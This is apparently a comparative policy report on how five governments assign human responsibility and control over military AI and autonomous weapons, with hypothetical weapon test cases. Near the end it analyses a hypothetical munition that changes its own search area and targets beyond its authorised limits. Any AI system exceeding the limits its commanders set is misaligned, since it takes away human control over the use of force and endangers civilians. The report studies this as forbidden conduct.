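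The department gives an Accountable Officer little help in choosing a model. It says that the technology's purpose, capabilities and limitations will guide the decision. It does not list the surroundings, although British, German and Dutch policy all make the necessary human role depend on them. A careful officer would consider nearby civilians anyway, because another rule requires controls in proportion to the likely and potential consequences. But the settings do not require anyone else to approve the choice of model, even for a weapon. An officer under pressure to bring a drone into service could choose light supervision, and would be accountable for that choice.

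The settings do not explain machine-machine teaming, which needs the most explanation. For example, one drone might find a vehicle and pass the target to another drone, which attacks it. The settings require a description of how people control such a pair but do not require a person to act between the detection and the attack.

### No forbidden class of weapon

The settings do not name any weapon that Australia rules out. Britain, France, Germany and the Netherlands all reject "fully autonomous" weapons, though some of them define the term narrowly. The Australian department does not use that term in the settings, and one of the benefits it hopes for is "trusted autonomy" that makes military "effects", which include strikes, more accurate and longer-lasting.

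The department also does not require a human to act before an attack. The settings make human judgement "central" to the lawful use of AI but do not specify when somebody has to exercise it, so the captain's drone could comply even though nobody approved the strike. Croft reported in *ADF outlines its AI responsibilities as it weighs up benefits* that people would make the "final button press". That may describe what the forces intend for most systems, but the settings do not require it.

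Weapons are subject to the general duty to obey the law and to Article 36 review. Staff who study, develop or buy a weapon that contains AI must seek legal advice as early as possible on whether it needs a review and at which stages. The Australian Government's *Australia's Submission to the UN Secretary-General's Report* (2025) adds that Australia will not deploy a capability that it cannot use in line with international law. This rules out only weapons that Australia could never use lawfully.

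The Conversation's *Australia’s new military AI policy comes at a crucial time* (2026) describes the reference to Article 36 as a meaningful commitment that few states have made, but the other four countries in this report have the same treaty obligation. Australia has, however, put unusual effort into how legal reviews are done. It has hosted yearly expert workshops on them since 2023 and contributed to a UN website for sharing practice. According to the research organisation RAND, the armed forces have also revised their review guide to add a "functional review" for technologies such as AI and autonomous systems.

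An Article 36 review assesses whether a weapon is lawful, not how much human judgement an attack needs. Article 36 does not require informed human judgement in targeting, although The Strategist's *The ADF is integrating AI faster than it can govern it* (2026) attributes that requirement to it. The duties of someone planning an attack are in other articles of the same treaty, particularly Article 57.

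Australia has no published ban, so much depends on reviews that outsiders cannot see. The Human Rights Commission complained to parliament that the process lacks transparency, that nothing compels a state to carry out a review, and that a state need not disclose the result. It wanted Australia to prohibit lethal technology that cannot work with an informed human in the loop. The parliamentary inquiry did not recommend this prohibition and concluded that existing law, including Article 36, was adequate.

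### The "system of control" of 2019

Not requiring a specific human action is consistent with what Australia had argued for years. In 2019 it gave the UN expert group the paper *Australia's System of Control and Applications for Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS* recorded it as accompanying another paper from 2018.

Lauren Sanders, a legal researcher and former army officer, describes the 2019 paper's system in detail in *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024). She writes that it has nine stages and may stretch over decades. First, a government decides what its forces are for and what they should buy. Later, engineers test and validate the weapon and lawyers review it. Commanders then limit its use through rules of engagement and targeting directives, and they evaluate each action afterwards so that the lessons can inform the earlier stages.

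Sanders compares this with the controls on a rifle. Before a soldier fires, others have decided to buy the rifle, confirmed that it shoots straight, checked that it is lawful, taught the soldier to use it and set rules for when he may fire. The soldier's decision comes last, but with an autonomous weapon the last human decision can come earlier. In her reading, a fully autonomous weapon with the right design and limits could lawfully carry out lethal strikes with no human intervention after the decision to deploy it.

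This works only if the earlier controls can replace the missing one. Sanders uses proportionality as her test. The military value of a target changes with the time, the place and the course of the battle, and nobody can calculate it by a formula. If a weapon cannot assess these factors adequately, a control at programming or deployment should prevent it from making strikes that depend on them. Sanders wanted Australia to decide which legal judgements a person must make in real time, but the 2026 settings do not do so.

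She also saw two dangers. The stages describe what a modern military does anyway, so a ministry could adopt the system without changing anything. And when many people share control, each may assume that the law is "someone else's problem".

The 2026 settings keep the main idea of 2019, that control comes from layers of policies, training and procedures at every stage, with evaluation after action. No single stage has to contain the decisive human act. The settings drop the nine stages, along with the rules of engagement and targeting directives that would define for a commander what a weapon may do on a particular day. They add the Accountable Officer. This addresses Sanders's second danger fairly well, because at any moment one official cannot claim that someone else was responsible for the weapon. It does less about the first, since a department could give existing managers the new title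 and carry on as before.

### Official statements on autonomous weapons

Australian statements to parliament and the UN from 2024 to 2026 also leave room for autonomous weapons. In 2024 the department told the parliamentary inquiry that these weapons could reduce casualties and the risk to its own personnel, but that it must use them lawfully. That May, Australia's submission to the UN on lethal autonomous weapon systems acknowledged their "potential benefits" and included sections on human control and accountability. French or German officials would be unlikely to write of such benefits, because their governments use "lethal autonomous weapon systems" to mean something they reject.

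Wong sounded much stricter at the Security Council in September 2025, when she said that "decisions of life and death must never be delegated to machines". Taken literally, this would rule out any weapon that selects the people or crews it kills. But she did not say what counts as a decision, and she was speaking about AI in nuclear weapons as well as in uncrewed systems. She may have meant the order to launch rather than the moment of the strike, as may also be true of the "final decision" in the French debate. The settings that came out six months later do not repeat her sentence.

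According to Sian Powell, Australia also opposes a new binding treaty because it considers existing humanitarian law enough. Its 2025 submission on military AI left autonomous weapons to the UN expert group in Geneva. SafeGround's *Australia and Autonomous Weapons* (2025), a campaign paper, objects, as some French MPs did, that the group's consensus rule lets a few states block progress. The Cove, the Australian Army's forum for professional discussion, noted in 2026 that Australia was not among the 42 states that called for meaningful human control the previous September. It described Australia's position as permissive and close to that of Britain and the United States, partners with which Australia has sponsored joint papers.

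### Principles without procedures

Most Australian critics accept the principles but complain that nobody has explained how to apply them. An article in The Conversation found the settings lacking in detail on implementation, monitoring, resources and reporting. For instance, testing is meant to be one of the main controls, but the department does not describe how it will test systems that may behave unpredictably in combat. The article also noted that Australia has no implementation roadmap like those of Britain and the United States.

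The Strategist calls for three additions: points at which software must wait for human review, a way to audit important decisions made with AI, and a clear statement of what Australia will not automate. It contrasts these requests with the money already committed, including A$12–15 billion for uncrewed systems. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and Escalation Risks in AUKUS Pillar II* proposes an independent body within the armed forces to assess high-risk systems before they enter service, with tests that simulate jamming and ambiguous contacts. This body would fill the clearest gap, because under the settings the official who wants a weapon can also be the one who accepts its risks.

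Defence officials answer that the safeguards are already part of how they work. Veñegas's *From hardware to algorithms* summarises a podcast from before a 2026 defence conference, in which Paul Robards, the department's chief data integration officer, and his colleague Andrew Seedhouse said that officers remain personally accountable for all decisions. They said AI ranks options for commanders, who have the final say and can trace each option back to its source data. Experimental systems run on ranges with physical limiters. Office and headquarters systems stay in isolated test environments until the department has vetted them.

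The settings task the Defence AI Centre, set up in 2024, with developing ways to monitor compliance. They also list outside scrutiny by parliamentary committees and the Auditor-General.

This answer is reasonable for software that advises a commander, but much less so for a weapon that fires by itself, because the commander does not make the final decision about the particular target. Parliamentary scrutiny has also been gentle. After its hearings in November 2025, the Parliament of Australia committee acknowledged that it had received limited evidence of how the department ensures its own compliance with international policy. The committee still said it was satisfied, and recommended that the government make sure the rules on autonomous systems are fit for purpose.

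In the meantime, an officer may lack guidance on which country's standard to apply, as an example in The Cove shows. An Australian commander receives a targeting recommendation from software supplied by an allied country. Allied analysts whom the commander has never met spent sixteen hours studying the target. The software's confidence level is 94 per cent. The commander has ninety seconds to authorise the strike, including thirty for the legal officer's advice. The commander asks whether they are working to the ally's standard or their own, and no published Australian doctrine answers that question.

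The Accountable Officer would help little here. The settings cover AI for use by the department, which presumably includes an ally's software, so some Australian official must have accepted its risks. But the foreign engineers who made the design choices do not answer to the department. If the software had a flaw like the 0.80 threshold, there might be no first officer in Canberra to ask about it, and the Australian file would contain only what the ally chose to share.

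The Cove proposes a new legal review whenever somebody updates or replaces the model behind such software. The department told parliament in 2024 that it reviews "materially modified" weapons, but the settings do not specify what counts as a material change or whether targeting software needs the same treatment. The forum also suggests procedures that units could try now. An operator would read out the recommendation, the software's confidence, the model's name and the origin of its data, and the commander would acknowledge each one. Riskier strikes would need a second person's approval. The legal officer would ask whether evidence from outside the AI shows that the target is lawful. These checks are useful, but doing them properly would take up a fair part of the ninety seconds.

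## What the five governments have signed together and separately

The oldest standard covering all five states dates from 2019, when the UN expert group on autonomous weapons adopted a set of guiding principles by consensus. Under the principle on responsibility, people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, since "accountability cannot be transferred to machines" (quoted in Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2026). Russia and the United States accepted the same sentence, so a government's agreement to it reveals little about how it will use its own weapons.

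### Who answers, according to the shared texts

Later texts have fewer supporters and say somewhat more. NATO adopted principles of responsible use for AI in 2021 and kept them when it revised its AI strategy in 2024. The United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in 2023. That year the Netherlands hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which ended with a call to action. A second summit, in Seoul in 2024, produced a "Blueprint for Action", and a third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, produced "Pathways to Action" (REAIM 2026). A summit hosted by France in February 2025 produced the Paris Declaration, which covers human control of weapons that use AI.

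| Text | Commitment on human responsibility | Endorsers among the five |
|---|---|---|
| NATO principles, 2021 | "clear human responsibility shall apply in order to ensure accountability" | Britain, France, Germany and the Netherlands; Australia is not a NATO member |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Military use of AI must be accountable, including "within a responsible human chain of command and control" | All five |
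| REAIM Blueprint, 2024 | Humans remain responsible and accountable, and can never transfer this to machines | All five |
| Paris Declaration, 2025 | No use of lethal autonomous weapons outside human control and a responsible chain of command | France and Germany are among them |
| REAIM Pathways, 2026 | States and individuals, "rather than machines and algorithms", bear legal and ethical responsibility | All five |

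The Paris Declaration is separate from the general statement on AI from the same summit. *Looking back at the AI Action Summit with Sofia Romansky*, from the Dutch think tank HCSS, lists the two documents separately and counts 60 signatories to the general statement. Britain's widely reported refusal to sign concerned the general statement, so it is not evidence of the British position on weapons.

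NATO's sentence requires that some human be responsible but does not specify which one. The Political Declaration adds a chain of command. This covers the captain who launches a radar-hunting drone and the colonel above her, but it is less clear how it applies to a civilian engineer who set the drone's recognition threshold four years earlier. The Pathways go further and make both states and individuals accountable for decisions at every stage of a system's life, including omissions as well as actions. Under the Pathways, a general's staff should answer for leaving a safety rule out of the drone's operating manual.

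The Pathways also encourage governments to set out clear chains of command so that individuals are responsible for each operation and for "relevant functions" before and after it. Their suggestions include digital forensics, good documentation and a clear process for investigations. Of the five governments, Australia comes closest to this with its Accountable Officer, whose role passes in writing from one official to the next. Britain divides responsibility among many people and requires officials to record who they are. The German AI concept requires records but does not name a single official for a weapon. All three arrangements are compatible with the Pathways, which encourage governments to act and let them choose how.

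### What "appropriate" involvement depends on

The texts agree much less on what the responsible people must do. NATO's principles require "appropriate levels of judgment and care". The REAIM Blueprint says states should maintain appropriate human involvement, including measures on judgement and control over the use of force. None of the texts in the table requires a person to approve each strike.

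The factors that the Pathways list as making human involvement appropriate include the operational context, the software's function and technical characteristics, the risks and benefits, and human factors such as training and fatigue. Fatigue is a useful addition because a tired supervisor may approve whatever the screen proposes, and the national policies cover the weapon and its surroundings much more fully than the person watching it. By including the operational context, the list also fills a gap in the Australian settings, which do not mention the surroundings among the factors that guide an officer's choice of control model. However, the list follows a sentence about decision-support systems, which should "support, not replace" human judgement, so an official could argue that it applies only to software that advises people, not to weapons that fire by themselves.

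In Geneva, the Dutch chair of the UN expert group put "context-appropriate human control and judgment" into the group's draft, and Bruun and colleagues report that the phrase gained broad support during 2025. It combines the British adjective, "context-appropriate", with nouns that the other governments prefer. In August 2025 France, Germany, the Netherlands and eight other European states submitted a working paper on the "human element". Bruun and colleagues cite it for the view that the human involvement the law requires depends on the context. They contrast this with "meaningful human control", which they read as implying constant, analytical decisions by a person. The Dutch government has used that term for a decade, but its version does not require such decisions and allows people to exercise control before launch. The Dutch signature on the paper is therefore consistent with Dutch policy,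 and it shows how close that policy is to the British one on this point.

States still disagree about whether human control and judgement are themselves legal duties. Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross told the group that humanitarian law already requires them implicitly. The United States answered that they are useful guidance for complying with the law but not existing legal requirements.

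Suppose the captain launches her drone over an empty desert without knowing how its software recognises a radar. It destroys an enemy radar and harms no civilians. If the law requires human judgement, she may have broken it, because she could not judge what the drone would attack. On the American view, she was careless but the attack itself may have been lawful. Germany is nearer to the Austrian view, having told the UN in 2025 that a weapon cannot comply with humanitarian law without an effective framework of human control. Britain ties human involvement to whatever people must do to meet their legal duties, which leaves more room to argue about whether the captain broke the law. The shared phrase does not settle that question, which is probably one reason so many states could accept it.

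### How much the shared texts bind

None of the texts in the table is a treaty. The Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, an analysis from the US military academy at West Point, stresses that the Declaration is not legally binding and does not alter its endorsers' obligations. It also notes that the Declaration covers uses ranging from weapons and decision-support software to payroll and recruitment. Because the same wording has to apply to all of these uses, it can include little that is specific to weapons.

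Endorsing a non-binding text can still affect what a government does. Germany co-chairs the Political Declaration's working group on oversight with Austria, which wants a binding protocol on autonomous weapons. Germany also reports that the Bundeswehr follows NATO's principles throughout the life of its AI weapons, and the German AI concept requires officials to check what they buy against those principles. Officials can therefore hold a project to the principles, although a court could not enforce them.

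NATO's principle of "governability" is stricter than the national policies. It requires that people be able to detect unintended consequences and take steps such as disengaging or deactivating a system that behaves in unintended ways. The Political Declaration contains a similar safeguard. The captain's drone has no radio link, so she cannot deactivate it if it starts diving on weather radars. Engineers could program it to shut down when it leaves its search area or exceeds its two hours, which might satisfy a lenient reading of the principle. But software that mistakes a weather radar for a military one does not detect its own mistake. A strict reading would therefore keep the drone out of service in the four NATO countries. Yet British policy accepts weapons that people control only by setting limits beforehand, and none of Germany's nine conditions requires a means of stopping a strike,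 so both governments evidently read the principle leniently.

The Paris Declaration is the only one of these texts whose endorsers rule out a class of weapon. The size of that class depends on what counts as control, and France and Germany both appear to count limits set before launch as control. The NATO principles and the REAIM Pathways contain no bans.

The United States, which the five must work with, uses its own formula. The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Like the British formula, it does not require a person to control the weapon by hand or approve each shot. The American military AI strategy of January 2026 treated moving too slowly as a greater danger than imperfect AI, and directed officials to buy AI under contracts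 that permit any lawful use. An allied force that adopts American targeting software therefore cannot assume that the supplier has built in limits stricter than the law, and has to add any such limits itself. The United States is also not among the 45 endorsers listed in REAIM's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), so allied officers cannot cite the Pathways to American colleagues as a common standard. The Political Declaration is a safer document to cite because the United States wrote it.

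### Two proposals for the UN expert group

The five governments have backed different proposals for rules on autonomous weapons. In 2022, France, Germany and the Netherlands joined Finland, Norway, Spain and Sweden in proposing a "two-tier" approach. In 2023, Britain and Australia joined the United States, Canada, Japan, Poland and South Korea in submitting draft articles on autonomous weapons.

Under the two-tier paper, states would ban lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. They would regulate all other lethal weapons with autonomous functions by preserving human responsibility, ensuring appropriate human control and reducing risks. The conditions that France and Germany later listed for human control, such as a precise framework for each mission, belong to this second tier. Germany coordinates the positions of several states in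 the two-tier group.

The draft articles start from a weapon's effects. States would not use a weapon that is by nature indiscriminate, that causes unnecessary suffering or that, for some other reason, nobody could use lawfully. They would not design one to attack civilians or to carry out attacks outside the responsibility of the command using it, or one whose expected harm to civilians would always be excessive. For all other autonomous weapons, users would have to be able to anticipate and control the effects as far as distinction and proportionality require. States could achieve this by limiting the types of target, the duration and the area, by training operators, or by fitting self-destruct or self-disabling mechanisms.

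Both proposals would allow the captain's drone with limits on target, time and place, and neither would require her to approve its dive. The two-tier group puts more emphasis on states' duty to ensure human control, while the draft articles treat control over a weapon's effects as a way to obey existing rules.

The two-tier paper and the draft articles differ more clearly on an unusual weapon, such as a hypothetical armed submarine that patrols a closed-off stretch of sea, chooses its own missions and takes no orders. If only enemy warships enter the area, every attack it makes happens to be lawful. The two-tier paper would still make the submarine illegal, because it operates outside human control and the chain of command. Under the draft articles, its legality would depend on the clause about command responsibility. A navy could argue that the admiral who sent the submarine out is still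 responsible for whatever it does. Britain already holds that nobody can remove human responsibility, and on that view the clause would prohibit nothing.

Supporters of the draft articles can reasonably answer that no navy wants a submarine that ignores orders, and that lawyers can apply a rule based on unlawful effects more easily than one based on control, which states define differently. The clarity of the two-tier group's ban also depends on the phrase "completely outside human control". But a ban based on control would prohibit such a submarine before it harmed anyone, and would express the five governments' shared view that people must command the use of force.

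The draft articles and the two-tier approach differ less in law than they appear to. The draft articles restate existing humanitarian law by design. The two-tier approach would make the ban on uncontrolled weapons explicit, which no treaty does now, but its supporters also base the ban on existing law. France told the UN in 2024 that states must prohibit lethal autonomous weapons that cannot offer lasting assurance of compliance with humanitarian law, and that fully autonomous lethal weapons are among them. On that argument, the new rule would spell out a duty that states already have. Bruun and colleagues describe the two-tier idea more generally as banning weapons that nobody can use in compliance with humanitarian law and limiting the rest. The draft articles also fit that description, so support for "two tiers" does not by itself distinguish France's position from Britain's.

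A new treaty could still change something even if it only repeated existing law, because governments would have agreed on which weapons break the rules. One state could then hold another to the text without first winning an argument about what distinction or proportionality implies. Supporters of a treaty consider this the main benefit, while Britain gave it as a reason for caution when it told the House of Lords that opponents could use legal instruments to hold others back.

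### Negotiations, votes and the review conference

In September 2025 Brazil read out a statement to the expert group on behalf of 42 states that were ready to negotiate an instrument based on the group's draft. The statement's central demand was procedural, although The Cove described it as a call for meaningful human control. It did not say whether the instrument should be legally binding.

| Government | Joined the 42 states | Position on new international rules |
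|---|---|---|
| France | Yes | Ready to negotiate within the UN weapons convention |
| Germany | Yes | Supports an international ban on fully autonomous weapons and rules for others |
| Netherlands | No | Has pursued a ban on fully autonomous weapons since 2022 |
| United Kingdom | No | Declined in 2024 to back a new treaty and considers existing law enough |
| Australia | No | Opposes a new binding treaty and considers existing law enough |

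The Netherlands probably did not join the statement because a Dutch ambassador was chairing the group, and a government in that position has good reason not to take sides in a dispute about what the group should do next. This explanation is imperfect, since the Netherlands had signed the paper on the human element only weeks before. But that paper concerned the meaning of human involvement, whereas joining the statement meant asking for a decision that the chair himself would have to broker. Given that the Dutch government accepted its advisers' call for a ban in 2022, its absence does not justify grouping it with Britain and Australia.

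Bruun and colleagues report a smaller dispute, in which Britain favoured a wider scope for the group's work. Some states wanted the group to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage targets. Britain, New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland and others argued that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that listing "identify" separately could narrow the work too far. Britain's own 2022 policy wording lists it separately. The British delegation was evidently willing to discuss a broad class of weapons, even while its government refused to adopt a definition at home.

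By September 2026 the group had a definition of lethal autonomous weapons, in a text that nearly 130 countries had agreed on, according to *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report carried by Geo News. The group works by consensus, so none of the five governments blocked it. This was a notable step for Britain, which had told the Lords that participants tend to treat a definition as the starting point for a ban. Britain may have thought a definition safer in a text that creates no new obligations.

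Votes in the UN General Assembly separate the five governments from the opponents of regulation but not from one another. None of the five voted against or abstained on the resolution of 1 December 2025, which asked the members of the weapons convention to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". It passed by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. The United States and Russia voted against it, and Poland, which had backed the draft articles with Britain and Australia, abstained. The Assembly's disarmament committee had approved the text a month earlier by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025). In 2026 support in the committee rose to 163 states, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

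The resolutions that the five governments sponsored show more about their positions than their votes do. Austria sponsored the 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons, and none of the five appears among the main co-sponsors that Bruun and colleagues list. On the same day, the Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI in general by 167 votes to 5. The Netherlands and South Korea sponsored it, and Australia, Britain, France and Germany co-sponsored it. Its main practical result was three days of informal exchanges in Geneva, planned for June 2026. All five governments were willing to sponsor a discussion of military AI, where they had little to lose, but they were more careful about weapons, including the three that support a ban.

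The weapons convention's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed such negotiations, but none of the five governments was in this group. France and Germany had joined all seven in the statement of the 42, which left open whether the instrument should be binding.

The conference instead gave the expert group two more years. *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), from the legal news service JURIST, reports that the group is to draw up an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and that states will decide only afterwards whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. It attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. The Associated Press'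 *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a significant achievement but acknowledged that people could view it positively or negatively.

The compromise lets all five governments postpone a difficult choice. France and Germany got the work on an instrument that they asked for in 2025, and Britain and Australia have not agreed that it will be binding. If the group produces a non-binding framework, Britain and Australia could accept it without changing their view that existing law is enough. A binding protocol would be harder for them to accept, though it would apply only to states that chose to join it. France, Germany and the Netherlands would then have to decide whether to accept legal limits on their own weapons that two close allies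 might refuse.

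## Five kinds of weapon tested against the five policies

Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Australia describe human responsibility in such different terms that the wording alone does not show which weapons their forces could use. The policies are easier to compare when each is applied to the same weapons. In every case we assume that the weapon works as designed, that its crew is properly trained, and that government lawyers have approved it under Article 36. A policy "permits" a use if that kind of use is acceptable under its text, and "forbids" it if a clause rules it out. If neither applies, an official has to decide.

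Governments rarely publish verdicts on particular kinds of weapon. When asked in 2022 for guidance on which weapons would be acceptable, Baroness Goldie, then a British defence minister, said that officials and military colleagues were still exploring processes, according to Parallel Parliament. Most of the verdicts below are therefore interpretations of general clauses, not decisions a ministry has announced.

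Most of the relevant French clauses come from the ethics committee, which can only advise. But the French government has put forward some of the same ideas. Building on the committee's recommendations, France (2021) proposed to the UN expert group that humans should always define and validate "a precise framework for the mission" and "make critical decisions over the use of force".

### A ship's gun in automatic mode

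British and Australian warships carry Phalanx, an American rapid-fire gun with its own radars, to shoot down incoming missiles. Dutch frigates use Goalkeeper for the same purpose. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers its last three kilometres in ten seconds, so in automatic mode the guns detect, track and fire without waiting for human approval. The crew chooses the mode and can make them hold fire, although ten seconds leaves little time to notice a mistake.

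All five policies permit weapons that automatically defend ships against missiles. The UK Ministry of Defence gives the defence of a ship against very fast missiles as an example of control without live supervision. In section 2.3 of its AI concept, the German defence ministry (BMVg) accepts that some shots need no human interaction, and that less interaction may be necessary at sea. The Dutch definition of an autonomous weapon excludes the Goalkeeper gun because the crew can intervene, and Dutch ministers called the gun vital to national security in 2022.

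In France, it makes little difference how officials classify the gun. The Defense Ethics Committee names the self-protection of ships as an area where PALWS have a decisive advantage, and its sixth principle (P6) excludes PALWS from any ban. If officials classified the gun as automated, it would face fewer conditions. In Australia, the AI settings may not apply at all if the gun follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. If a newer version used AI, the settings would allow a human on the loop as one form of control.

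The permission to use automatic mode depends on where the ship is. Suppose a frigate sails from the open sea into a strait with ferries and light aircraft, and its captain leaves the gun in automatic mode for six hours because switching it back is inconvenient. The German argument about distance from civilians no longer holds, and the British argument depends on a threat too fast for a person to counter. A careful captain would use automatic mode when an attack is likely and switch it off afterwards.

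In 1996 a Phalanx gun on the Japanese destroyer *Yūgiri* shot down an American attack aircraft that was towing a practice target. Both airmen ejected and survived. Although the gun was automatic, investigators traced the error to a gunnery officer who had ordered it to fire before the aircraft was out of range.

If an airman had died and the ship had belonged to one of the five navies, the five policies would overlap considerably on who was responsible. In Britain, the operators and their commanders would be responsible for using the gun. The French committee would first ask who decided to use it in that environment and whether the deployment complied with doctrine. German policy holds people responsible for the decision to use a weapon and for its settings, but doesn't specify a particular office. In the Netherlands, responsibility would rest mainly with the commander who decided to use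 the gun and the sailor who switched it on. Australia would add an Accountable Officer if the gun contained AI, and would otherwise rely on the ordinary chain of command.

### A munition with no radio link over empty land

Germany is buying loitering munitions. In written questions to the federal government in March 2026, the AfD called a recently announced purchase remarkable because earlier coalitions had struggled for almost two decades over giving the Bundeswehr armed drones. The AfD named two German companies, Helsing and Stark Defence, as examples of firms whose AI the forces were testing or might use later.

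Helsing says that its HX-2 munition can search for and attack targets without a continuous data link, and that a person stays in or on the loop for all critical decisions. On a mission without a link, both statements can be true only if people make the critical decisions beforehand. In its 18 questions, the AfD did not ask what an operator sets before launch or whether she can call off an attack. How any real munition fares under the five policies depends heavily on those two facts, so this test uses a hypothetical one.

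Suppose a lieutenant-colonel launches a munition that recognises armoured vehicles in camera images. She limits it to a four-kilometre square of abandoned farmland and to thirty minutes, after which it crashes without exploding. It has no radio link, so she cannot stop it. Her staff have checked that no civilians are in the square.

This is close to the captain's radar-hunting drone, but the target is harder to define. Some military ambulances are armoured, and from above they can look much like troop carriers. An area without civilians may still contain medics, wounded soldiers or a crew trying to surrender. The profile therefore has to exclude marked ambulances, and the testers have to check that the software can detect the markings through mud and camouflage netting.

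Under the British policy, her limits could count as control through "operational parameters". An official would still have to judge whether they were enough, because the ministry considers the type of human control case by case. The empty land, the short duration and the type of target favour approval, but a duty holder who doubted that the software could recognise ambulances would have grounds to refuse.

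The French committee's opinion permits the munition more directly. A commander has assessed the situation and set limits of space and time, so the weapon fits the definition of a PALWS, and guideline G6 allows her to use it within those limits. The committee also says that the greater a function's possible impact and the less supervision it gets, the more extensively engineers must prove that it works. A munition that nobody can supervise would therefore face the most demanding tests.

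One safeguard the committee suggests, self-destruction if the machine loses contact with command, does not suit this munition, which never has contact and would destroy itself at launch. The committee allows other safeguards, so a timer and a hard boundary on the search area might be enough. The French government's own proposal is less clear, because "critical decisions" could include the choice of a particular vehicle, which nobody makes, or could mean only the launch and its limits, which the lieutenant-colonel has decided.

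Under German policy the munition cannot be a LAWS, because it attacks vehicles. It has the precise mission framework that section 3.3.5 requires. But in section 3.3.4.1 the BMVg also lists automated monitoring of a system's results during the mission among the functions necessary for putting AI into service. This munition cannot send its results to anyone. Onboard software could check the munition's performance, but the BMVg does not say whether that would count. An official would also have to explain why the Bundeswehr had bought a weapon with no communications link, when the policy calls for human interaction "whenever possible".

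The Dutch position is similar. The lieutenant-colonel has made a conscious and informed decision in the wider loop, but the munition lacks the remote monitoring and means of intervention that the advisers listed in 2021. Their list is not binding, so the defence minister could still approve the munition after the weapons review.

Australian policy leaves the matter to the Accountable Officer, who must choose a control model. The Department of Defence also requires AI that can "meaningfully accommodate human-machine interactions". A screen on which the lieutenant-colonel draws the search area might satisfy that requirement, because the department does not specify when the interaction must happen.

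Suppose the munition destroys an armoured ambulance and kills two medics. If the lieutenant-colonel knew that medics were using the track through the square, she would bear the main responsibility in all five countries. If she had no reason to expect them and the testers had never shown the software a muddy ambulance, investigators would turn to the people who approved the weapon. France and Australia have the clearest procedures for identifying them, through the French committee's map of responsibilities and the Australian record of accepted risks. In Britain, JSP 936 should lead investigators to whoever was responsible for the training data. German officials must document how they tested the weapon, but the concept does not say which of them would be responsible. In the Netherlands, perhaps no individual would be legally liable.

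### The same munition over a town, set to attack people

If the lieutenant-colonel moves the square over an inhabited town and changes the target from armoured vehicles to people carrying rifles, the munition still flies for thirty minutes and nobody can stop it.

The law of armed conflict would almost certainly forbid this launch, whatever the national policy. The camera might detect a rifle, but the person carrying it could be a police officer, a wounded soldier or a teenager who found it. Someone carrying a pipe could also match the profile. The lieutenant-colonel cannot judge in advance whether each possible attack would be lawful. The more interesting question is whether any of the five policies would stop her without relying entirely on the law.

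Dutch policy would probably forbid using this weapon in an inhabited town. The government rejects weapons that are not under meaningful human control, and the person using it does not know enough about the people in the town to exercise that control. The government's advisers would allow autonomous attacks on enemy fighters only where the danger to civilians is minimal, which is unlikely in an inhabited town. The outcome is not quite certain because ministers declined to define meaningful human control.

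German policy probably also forbids the launch. The footnote on LAWS does not apply, because the ministry bought this munition to destroy vehicles, so its primary purpose is not to kill people, and its software does not learn. But in section 2.3 the BMVg says that the necessary degree of human interaction may be lower at sea than in urban areas. At sea, a particular shot can require no human interaction, so a shot in a town should require at least some, and none is possible once this munition is in the air. However, a lawyer who wanted to permit the launch could use the word "may" to argue that the policy allows it.

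Neither the British nor the French text bans autonomous weapons that target people, or the use of autonomous weapons in towns. The UK Ministry of Defence requires respect for everyone whom AI affects, including the targets of military action, and wants human life to have priority "while taking account of military necessity". An official who took that seriously would refuse such weapons, but the decision would still be the official's. The Defense Ethics Committee considers it fair to ask whether a PALWS should be able to target and open fire at all, and answers that each case needs a risk analysis that includes ethical principles. In both countries, the duty to obey humanitarian law will probably decide the matter before these softer rules do.

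The Australian settings do not mention towns or human targets either. The "human-centric" principle requires staff to consider a system's planned, likely and potential effects on people. The Accountable Officer would have to document and accept the danger to residents, and might reasonably be unwilling to do so.

If the munition killed the teenager, the case against the lieutenant-colonel would be much stronger than in the ambulance example, because she launched a weapon that she knew could not tell fighters from civilians in that place. In all five countries, the courts would decide whether she was criminally liable, and the Dutch rule on knowingly accepted risks would fit her case well. Whoever allowed the software to include people as a target type would also have to justify that decision.

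### A weapon that changes its own limits

Suppose the munition finds no vehicle in the first twenty minutes. It calculates that the enemy has probably moved east and crosses its boundary towards a village. There it begins to treat lorries as targets because it has found nothing armoured.

In the test case, the munition itself works out the second search area or the new type of target. An officer can properly produce similar behaviour. For example, she might program the munition to search one square for twenty minutes and then a second, provided her staff have checked both squares and she has approved both before launch. The weapon then moves to a new area without changing any of its limits.

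French policy forbids this most clearly. Under guideline G6, a PALWS should never be able to leave its framework unless the chain of command intervenes, so the munition breaks the guideline even before it reaches the village. It also breaks G7, because command has not validated the new framework. If the munition acts without anyone having assessed the new situation, it becomes a LAWS. The government agrees on the main point. The defence ministry condemned weapons of this kind in a statement in ActuIA, and the government's 2021 proposal requires that people always define the mission.

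German policy forbids it too. Section 3.3.5 requires people to set the types of target and the area precisely, and here the software has changed both. The BMVg also requires its staff to manage the risk of "arbitrary goal change", which it describes as a system altering its aim unnoticed or unintentionally. The LAWS footnote again does not apply, because it concerns persons and the targets here are lorries.

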